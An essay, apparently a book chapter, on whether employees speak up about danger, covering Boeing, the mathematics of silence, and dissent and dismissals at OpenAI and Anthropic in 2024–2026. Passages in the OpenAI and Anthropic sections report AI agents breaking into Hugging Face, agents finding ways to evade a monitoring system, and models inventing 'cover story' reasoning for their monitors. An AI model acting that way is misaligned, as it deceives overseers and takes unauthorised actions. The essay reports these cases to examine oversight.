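Some warnings reach the people in charge but don't prevent an accident. Noort and colleagues analysed transcripts of cockpit voice recordings from 172 air accidents and found that in 170 of them, a member of the flight crew had spoken up about a danger. The crew's responses to warnings helped explain how much people spoke up, as did power distance, a measure of how far people in a culture accept inequality of rank.

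The study covers only accidents, not flights that landed safely after someone spoke up and the captain listened, so it can't show how often speaking up works. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to speak, because they could die in a crash. An engineer whose software endangers strangers has less to lose by staying quiet. The recordings do show that some accidents happen even though someone spoke up, contrary to the common assumption that silence is always a cause. In *Safety listening in organizations*, a review of research on how people respond to warnings, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) note that investigators often find failures of listening behind safety incidents.

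Boeing's response to the MAX crashes shows the limits of urging employees to speak up about safety. The company launched Speak Up in 2019 and added a slogan for the whole workforce in 2020, "Seek, Speak & Listen". The FAA panel observed that Boeing focused on "Speak" and gave little or no attention to "Seek" and "Listen". Boeing didn't consistently tell employees what came of their reports. Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022.

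The panel also heard that Boeing and FAA managers had sometimes agreed to overrule technical specialists without consulting them. Some of those specialists were Boeing employees whom the FAA authorises to check designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. Others told the panel that, after raising concerns, they had received assignments they hadn't asked for or noticed a change in their managers' behaviour.

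The panel praised a Boeing programme that trained employees to explain safety management to colleagues, and noted that the company's safety training had become more practical each year. Boeing acknowledged that there was "more work to do", according to ABC17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. Dave Calhoun, then chief executive, responded by urging "all teammates to use their voices to speak up", which again left it to employees to raise concerns. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

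The panel did not investigate individual accidents, so it could not establish that any particular warning was lost. It described a company whose leaders wanted reports but had not made sure that the reports would reach them or lead to any changes.

### Estimating risk when nobody objects

When leaders hear no objections, how reassured they should be depends on how likely people would have been to speak up if something were wrong. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

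Suppose a product has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and that if the flaw exists, each of 20 engineers has a 30% chance of noticing it. There are no false alarms, so nobody reports a flaw in a sound product. Let s be the chance that an engineer who notices the flaw speaks up. If the engineers act independently, Bayes' rule gives the risk that remains when all 20 stay silent:

P(flaw | silence) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.3s)²⁰ ÷ [0.1 × (1 − 0.3s)²⁰ + 0.9]

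The top line is the chance that the flaw exists and nobody mentions it. The bottom line adds the 90% chance that the product is sound, in which case silence is certain.

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of having a flaw, and each of 20 engineers has a 30% chance of noticing it if it exists. If engineers who notice the flaw speak up half the time, each has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% chance of reporting it and an 85% chance of staying quiet. The chance that all 20 stay quiet about a real flaw is 0.85²⁰, or about 3.9%. If nobody reports a flaw, the chance that the product has one falls from 10% to 0.0039 ÷ 0.9039, or about 0.4%, so the engineers' silence is a good reason to think the product is much safer.

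If engineers who notice a real flaw speak up only one time in twenty, each of the 20 engineers has a 1.5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.985²⁰, or about 74%, and the risk that a flaw exists despite their silence is 0.0739 ÷ 0.9739, or about 7.6%. On average, six of the engineers would know about a real flaw, yet leaders would learn almost nothing from their silence.

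| How often engineers who notice a flaw speak | Chance that nobody reports a real flaw | Risk that remains after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| Half the time | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| One time in twenty | 74% | 7.6% |
| Never | 100% | 10% |
| All of them or none, with equal chances | 50% | 5.3% |

In every row, the leader receives no reports, so she can't tell from her inbox how often her engineers speak up. If she believes they speak up half the time when they really do so one time in twenty, she will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 18. She may make this mistake most easily after a successful campaign, because she will probably take the silence as a sign that the staff now agree with her.

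In the last row of the table, the engineers' silence is correlated. On half of the teams, everyone who notices the flaw reports it, and on the other half nobody does. The average engineer still speaks up half the time, but the chance that nobody reports a real flaw rises from 3.9% to just over 50%. The chance that a flaw exists when nobody has reported one rises from 0.4% to 5.3%. Adding engineers doesn't lower that risk if they all speak or stay quiet together. It is still 5.3% with 200 engineers, whereas silence from 200 engineers acting independently would almost rule out a flaw.

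A weaker correlation also raises the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something silences the whole team, and that otherwise each engineer independently has a 50% chance of speaking up. The remaining risk is about 1.5%, more than three times what it would be without the shared silence.

Employees who know about the same problem may all keep quiet for the same reasons. Of the 34 people in the study by Milliken and colleagues who had kept a concern to themselves, 26 said that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Engineers on one team have the same manager, read the same memos and hear the same stories about what happened to the last person who complained. Publicised dismissals, such as those at OpenAI in 2026, could silence many people at once.

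Failures to notice can be correlated too. If a memo convinces the whole coastguard team that the software works at night, all 20 engineers may miss the fault for the same reason, and it is as likely to go unreported as if they had all agreed to hide it. Noort and colleagues call this "unconcerned silence" and distinguish it from withheld concern. Making it safer to speak would do nothing to reduce it, so someone would have to test the software at night.

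### Whether a dispute over a contract affects technical reports

A company could accept all of this but reply that it has persuaded its staff only about a contract. Engineers who have learned not to argue about the coastguard's treatment of migrants may still report that the software misses small boats, because finding faults is their job.

Some evidence supports this reply. About a quarter of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects, and most of that group could raise problems with their own tasks but not wider concerns about the organisation. Schwappach and Gehring found that willingness to speak up varied substantially with the kind of mistake. An AI practitioner in Widder and colleagues' study said that a big enough ethical problem becomes a "product question", which suggests that her company took technical and commercial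 problems more seriously than ethical ones. At Meta in June 2026, an employee filed an incident report about the exposed computer recordings while colleagues were still petitioning against the program that made them, so the dispute evidently hadn't stopped everyone from reporting a fault.

But there are reasons to expect silence about a contested product to affect reports of danger too. Twenty-three per cent of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees said they weren't generally comfortable raising problems with their superiors. Milliken and Morrison argued in an earlier paper that silence can spread from one subject to others as employees come to believe that speaking up is generally dangerous. And if colleagues decide that an engineer is a troublemaker because she opposed the contract, they may hear her later report about small boats as another attempt to stop it.

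Spillover also seems more likely when a concern is partly moral and partly technical. Turner at Google worried about a sealed military network that no trained person can monitor. This is a technical problem, but it exists only because of a disputed contract, so an engineer can't easily report it without seeming to reopen the dispute. Reporting an ordinary software bug carries much less of that risk, so a company could have an excellent record on bugs and still hear little about the dangers of its most contested product.

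There is little direct evidence on whether pressure to agree about a contested product also discourages employees from reporting danger. Noort and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers had not yet directly compared speaking up about safety with speaking up about other matters at work. The interviews with AI teams covered ethical criticism but didn't measure fault reports. Neither Edmondson's hospital study nor the Boeing review followed the same employees through a dispute over a contract to see whether their technical reports changed. Such an effect is a plausible risk of internal persuasion, but nobody can yet estimate its size.

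The company could plant equal numbers of harmless faults in test versions of the software before and after a campaign, and record how many its engineers reported. Comparing only the total number of fault reports before and after wouldn't settle the matter, for the reason Edmondson discovered in her hospital units. If the share of planted faults reported fell among teams that had received the memo but not among teams that hadn't, the memo would be the likely cause. The company would also learn roughly how often its engineers notice and report a fault, which its leaders need to know before they can be reassured by a lack of reports.

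## Dissent and dismissals at OpenAI

Leaders learn even less from a lack of complaints when people have signed a promise not to complain. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that barred them from even mentioning it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI soon dropped those terms, but in October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers without saying publicly which rule any of them had broken.

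### The exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms in May 2024, as senior safety staff were leaving. Samuel reports in *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded* that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced their departures on the same day. They had led the superalignment team, which worked on making AI systems pursue their makers' goals. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time.

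Few former employees had been so blunt. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in the company's governance division, could speak because he had refused to sign the agreement, although he expected this to cost him equity that made up most of his family's wealth. The agreements also affected people who hadn't yet signed one. If an employee thought the company was launching products too fast, a colleague who had just resigned couldn't tell her whether he thought so too.

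Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the clause but should have. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power, which Altman had signed in April 2023. A chief executive may well sign papers without studying every clause. But never having taken anyone's equity is a poor defence, because the threat of losing it can keep people quiet without being carried out. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity, and released them from their non-disparagement terms unless those terms bound both sides.

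### The letter on a right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to allow public criticism that did not reveal trade secrets, and not to punish employees who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

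The last request is the hardest for a company to grant, because the employee would decide whether the other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

The signatories offered little detail about dangers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in a New York Times article about the letter. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that the agreements the signatories had signed might explain the lack of detail. That is plausible, but they may also have had nothing worse to report. Because OpenAI had bound its former staff to silence, outsiders could not tell which was true, and this hurt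 the company too if the complaints were weak.

Some employees did criticise OpenAI openly after that. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the company's subpoenas to nonprofit groups that had criticised it didn't "seem great". He kept his job, but he wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. If a senior employee thought that about such a mild remark, junior colleagues may have thought it too.

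### A contract announced on a Friday night

In late February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to accept terms allowing any lawful use of its AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google responded with a joint petition, "We Will Not Be Divided", which opposed the use of their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that can kill without human oversight (Lee 2026, Business Insider). The organisers argued that the government was relying on each company's staff not knowing where the others stood. They were trying to prevent the pluralistic ignorance that can develop inside a single company from developing between companies.

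On Thursday 26 February, Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's main red lines, on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Late on Friday he announced that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, and said the agreement respected both limits. But the extract that OpenAI published let the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes" and relied heavily on existing law to define what was off limits. Employees who had read Thursday's memo could reasonably have expected firmer exclusions. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI research scientist, wrote publicly that he didn't think the deal was worth it.

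On Monday Altman posted a memo he had sent to staff. He wrote that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal on Friday. He said he had been trying to calm the dispute between Anthropic and the government, but the result looked "sloppy" and "opportunistic". He also wrote that OpenAI and the Pentagon were adding a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies.

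Altman apologised for the timing and appearance of the deal, but not for making it. The new clause was a larger concession, because it closed a gap that critics had found in the published terms. It is hard to judge how much employees helped to win it, since customers were also deleting ChatGPT that weekend.

At an all-hands meeting the next day, Altman told employees that they didn't get to weigh in on whether particular military operations were good or bad, according to CNBC. OpenAI argues this more fully in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, where it accepts that governments' use of AI can "concentrate state power" and reduce human judgement in important decisions, and argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide on the uses and limits. This is a good answer to an employee who wants a veto over air strikes, but a weaker one to an employee who objects to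 the contract, because OpenAI still has to decide for itself what to sell and on what terms.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March. She accepted that AI had an important role in national security, but wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied that the agreement offered a workable path to responsible military use and ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

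Kalinowski objected mainly to how OpenAI had reached its decision, but the company's reply addressed the decision itself. OpenAI could have met much of her objection by showing senior staff the draft terms a week earlier. It at least told employees about the contract as soon as it was agreed and then argued with them about it, which is more than Google did two months later.

### The pacing petition

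On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included 394 OpenAI employees.

OpenAI's leaders supported the petition, although it looks like a staff revolt on the scale of the early petitions at Google. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording, and that pacing AI as models grow more capable was "in everyone's interest" (Axios, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a company statement that the world might at some point need to pace AI's advance.

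An employee therefore took little risk by signing, and the 394 signatures are almost no evidence of how many people at OpenAI would criticise the company. The signatories also addressed their request to the government and did not ask OpenAI to change anything on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the shared view that a slowdown may soon be necessary but no single company can risk going first. This is a version of the argument that others would do it anyway. It may be right, but it lets people worry openly about the pace of AI without disagreeing with anything their employer is currently doing.

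### Three dismissals

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

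A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They each also posted a short account on X.

Korbak was METR's technical point of contact during the investigation. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. By his account, OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his reply from a post: "Talking to METR was my job." In the letter, the three add that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still writing its policies during it, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

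Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She wrote in a letter that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email as its reason for dismissing her. The company had granted her that access for recruiting, she said, and the IT department didn't remove it when she told them she no longer needed it and asked them to. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she wrote, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end her access.

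Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch it misbehaving. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The letter doesn't include the reason OpenAI gave him for his dismissal. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three because they put safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

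The three also denied rumours that they were the source of a 1 September article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised security concerns. They pointed out that the article had damaged their efforts to limit models that nobody can monitor. They had also heard allegations about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised these with them.

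OpenAI responded within a day with a memo to staff and a public statement, again alleging that the three had mishandled information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the public statement, in which OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

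### Agreed, disputed and undisclosed

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three abruptly or that their jobs involved sensitive information. Korbak doesn't deny talking to METR at length, Balesni doesn't deny sharing edited documents with outsiders, and Wang doesn't deny opening the email. All three say their actions were permitted, part of their jobs or, in Wang's case, accidental.

OpenAI refers to clear policies, while the letter describes policies that were still being developed. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI had a clear written rule about confidential material that its safety staff had long interpreted loosely with the company's approval, or at least without its objection. The letter relies more on the "norms" of the time than on written permission, which would fit this explanation but doesn't prove it. OpenAI has published an account of the confidentiality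 and publication terms for outside testers, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) added advice on such work in May. But the dispute is about what employees may tell the testers.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed which policy each person broke, what information was involved or who received it. It also hasn't said whether anyone had warned them, or whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs. That last fact would help most in judging the dismissals. Korbak's dismissal would look selective if other employees had routinely sent METR the same kind of material without trouble, but it would look like ordinary enforcement if he had sent something nobody else would have sent.

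Without those facts, nobody outside OpenAI can establish the motive. Balesni's explanation may be right, but it is an inference by someone who had just lost his job. It is suspicious that all three worked on safety, but safety researchers also handle confidential findings and talk to outside evaluators more than most of their colleagues do, so a strict information policy would catch more of them even if it were applied fairly to everyone. The petition doesn't help explain the dismissals either. The letter credits Wang with coining the term "pacing", but Altman had publicly supported the idea. Wang's own account of her dismissal concerns an executive's email, not an outside safety group.

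OpenAI had made a similar decision in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays a report that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent three outside researchers a safety document for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive, and that this was normal at OpenAI at the time. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him for raising security concerns. His defence is much like Balesni's. Either OpenAI has twice punished researchers for something it used to tolerate, or its researchers have twice misjudged what counted as sensitive. Either way, a clearer rule after the first dispute might have prevented the second.

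### How an unexplained dismissal affects colleagues

Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct considered normal last month was now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is". That uncertainty could be a problem even if OpenAI was entirely right to dismiss them.

Suppose a safety researcher deals with outside evaluators in ten ways, such as sending them test results, explaining a chart or answering a question late at night. Each is worth 1 to her, and her job is worth 50. She hears that the company has fired a colleague over one of the ten, but not which. If each is equally likely to be the forbidden one, and doing that one would certainly get her fired, each carries an expected loss of 50 ÷ 10 = 5. Since this is more than 1, she gives up all ten. She would still do so if the company caught only a quarter of offenders, because the expected loss from each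 would be 1.25. If the company had named the forbidden one, she would have given up only that one.

Everyone who hears that a colleague was fired faces the same calculation, whether or not the colleague deserved it, so a whole safety team may pull back at once. Outside evaluators would then get less help, and they might not notice, because they can't know what the employees would otherwise have told them.

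A company may have good reasons to say little. Describing the mishandled information could reveal it, and a public account of three people's misconduct could harm them further or lead to a lawsuit. But OpenAI could explain the rule without describing the case. For example, it could tell staff that they may discuss an incident's causes with METR but must ask before sharing details of how a model was trained. The three asked for roughly this when they urged the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

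There is little evidence of how strongly the dismissals affected the people who stayed. The letter says that former colleagues were afraid to speak, but it was written by people with an obvious interest in the matter. Forlini described a debate going on inside OpenAI, so the news didn't silence everybody, and in November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' strongest unreleased models. Wang may also have added to the fear she was describing by telling those still at the company that the message was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next", a lesson some might not have drawn from OpenAI's own statement.

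The three could at least make their case in public. Three years earlier, a departing employee who signed OpenAI's exit agreement and then published such a letter would have risked losing all the equity they had earned.

### Robinson's criticism and the new reviews

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, left after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and called for rigour like that of a nuclear plant. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).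 OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices and slows down when it needs to.

Robinson's view deserves some weight because he had to describe the company's safety work before each launch, so he would have seen how much time that work got. Leike had made much the same complaint more than two years earlier. But both men are describing an atmosphere, and people who were content with it had less reason to write about it.

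The company had some evidence on its side. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause shows that OpenAI will accept a serious disruption to its work once something has gone wrong, but Robinson was asking for more care beforehand.

On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman had promised independent evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their case as a pretext to limit that access or end its work with METR. Three weeks after the dismissals became public, METR published a critical report on the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had tested the system for three weeks. They found several ways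 for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The report suggests that outside access can lead to improvements, but it describes the system in July, so it can't show whether evaluators have had the same freedom since October.

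In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Wang had helped lead the safety-case programme, so the company evidently didn't abandon her work when it dismissed her.

These reviews give a worried employee a set time to object, before a launch date makes objecting harder. Whether she does may depend on what she thinks happened to Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A reviewer reading a safety case sees only the evidence its writers included, so somebody on the team would have to mention any failed test they left out. OpenAI could show that it welcomes such reports by telling staff, after each review, which objections delayed a model and what the company changed as a result.

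## The safety mission as an argument at Anthropic

Jan Leike and David Robinson left OpenAI complaining that the company rushed products out at the expense of safety. Anthropic's leaders talk about danger constantly and treat it as a reason to build. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. By November 2026, Anthropic had more than 5,000 staff and had just sold shares to the public. Its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

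The contested product at Anthropic is the company's most capable AI. Management already agrees that it could kill people, so an employee who raises that danger as an objection has to argue about what follows from it.

### Three premises

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the company's strategy a "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic can raise the standard for the whole industry by building AI responsibly and still succeeding commercially. The argument has three premises: powerful AI is coming anyway, a careful developer at the frontier improves the outcome, and staying at the frontier takes revenue and speed.

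The first premise is strong if it means only that rivals would carry on without Anthropic. Critics reply that Anthropic helps to make the race inevitable. Nate Soares, a longtime AI safety researcher who posts as So8res, argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances" (So8res, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety signed a statement that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and quotes it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

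Anthropic answers that it has tried to change these circumstances. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation modelled on the FAA's, and he later published an essay asking the industry to slow down. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* reported that President Trump called such appeals a "hoax", which suggests that the circumstances are hard to change. But Anthropic also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled this better.

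The second premise is harder to test. Rival laboratories have adopted similar safety frameworks, but *Two Anthropics* (Dubach) points out that shared pressure from regulators could explain this just as well. Amodei defended the company's record in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate (reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, 2026). He cited strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for SB 53, a California law on transparency about AI risks, at a time when regulation was unpopular. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique, concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. But even a careful developer may not be careful enough for the task. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has had no incident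 as severe as the Hugging Face break-in (*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton, 2026).

On the third premise, Amodei told Calvin that the race to the top works far better when the company running it is at the frontier. Benton objects that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm. The business analyst Ben Thompson argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety lets it feel justified in aggressively favouring its business.

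Anthropic can point to revenue it has given up by delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are good evidence of sincerity, but Anthropic has remained one of the leading AI companies and hasn't yet had to choose between safety and that position.

### When stopping would be safer

An employee could accept all three premises and still not know how much danger would justify stopping. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of a catastrophe is 10% if a careless company leads and 5% if Anthropic does. Researchers then discover that every company's models deceive their testers more than expected, and the risks rise to 40% and 20%. The case for racing now looks stronger even though both risks have quadrupled, because the advantage of having Anthropic in front has grown from 5 percentage points to 20.

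That comparison leaves out the possibility that rivals would stop too. Let R be the risk if a careless company leads, A the risk if Anthropic leads, and S the risk if everyone slows down. If Anthropic stops and there is a chance q that the others follow, the risk is qS + (1 − q)R. Stopping is therefore safer when

q > (R − A) ÷ (R − S)

The table takes S to be 2%.

| Risk if a careless company leads | Risk if Anthropic leads | Chance that others follow, above which stopping is safer |
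|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 63% |
| 40% | 20% | 53% |
| 40% | 36% | 11% |

In the last row, Anthropic is only slightly safer than its rivals, so even a small chance of starting a general slowdown would justify stopping. Much of the dispute is about how much safer Anthropic is and how likely others are to follow if it stops. Nobody can measure either well, and a company that profits from building has an incentive to overestimate its safety advantage and underestimate the chance that others would follow.

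### Two memos from Amodei

In July 2025 WIRED reported a Slack message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He said the Gulf might have $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money.

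Amodei distinguished between taking the money and building large data centres in the region. He still opposed the data centres because they could give authoritarian governments power over AI. He also warned that investors could gain influence through the implied promise of more money later. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the company's next funding round that September.

This memo passes the completeness test better than Kent Walker's memo at Google or Palantir's wiki, since Amodei volunteered the facts most likely to put readers off. It also shows the effect of the third premise, that Anthropic must stay at the frontier. Someone who accepts that premise will find it hard to refuse any large source of money that comes without formal control, and Amodei had just explained why there are other kinds of control.

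Amodei's memo on the Pentagon deal that OpenAI made after Anthropic's refusal was much less careful. The Information reported in March 2026 that he told staff OpenAI's safeguards were largely "safety theater". He wrote that OpenAI had accepted the deal because it cared about placating its employees, whereas Anthropic cared about preventing abuses. He worried most that OpenAI's account would convince OpenAI's own staff. After the leak, he apologised for the tone and said the memo didn't reflect his considered views.

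Amodei had a point about the terms, which OpenAI soon tightened. His claim about motives was a guess that flattered his readers. That claim also bears on the second premise, because staff who believe rivals only pretend to care about safety will think it more important for Anthropic to win.

### The scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that unilateral commitment in the third version, published in February 2026. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

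TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic may rarely lead for long, however. CA23 estimates that its lead will be less than a month when it most needs one.

Alex Turner's objection to Google abandoning its weapons pledge applies here too, especially since Anthropic could easily have foreseen competition in 2023. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility, and he may be right that a lone pause would achieve little. But Anthropic couldn't fairly tell staff that its values haven't changed, because the earlier policy could have required a pause that the new one doesn't. Anthropic was at least open about the reversal and gave the real reason for it.

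The company now also publishes safety goals with target dates. One, set in February, was to find ways round its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic declared "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027 and reported success in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Employees can check whether the company has met a goal like that, but the goal commits it only to doing safety work, not to stopping if the work fails.

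### Coxon's resignation and the Axios report

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after four months as a researcher there. He wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't taken the stakes to heart, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Coxon shared the company's view of the danger but rejected the company's argument.

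*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity* (Axios, 2026) reported that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Critics often dismiss such warnings as hype meant to raise AI companies' valuations, but that explains his poorly. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

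Two colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

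Coxon also wrote that many executives soften their language for the press. Soares gives a possible example from the same month. When the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon hadn't mainly been talking about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that interpretation almost immediately.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some models invented "cover story" reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training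 new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

Mills doesn't separate the two companies' employees, so the report doesn't show how common these doubts are at Anthropic. The complaint about executives also seems to conflict with Marks's remark. Both could be true if senior people worry more about superintelligence in general but know less about how the newest model behaves in tests. Senior people could also be as worried as their staff but carry on because they believe the argument for staying ahead. In that case, more warnings about the danger wouldn't change their minds.

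An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

### Why staff expect so much of AI

If leaders have persuaded their staff of anything, it is most likely the first premise. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and the American public when AI would be able to do various tasks. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

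A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), describes how the two surveys differed. Anthropic polled its staff internally and 1,334 responded, equal to roughly a quarter of the workforce it had by November. A polling firm surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Only the public could answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers. These differences are unlikely to account for the 52-point gap.

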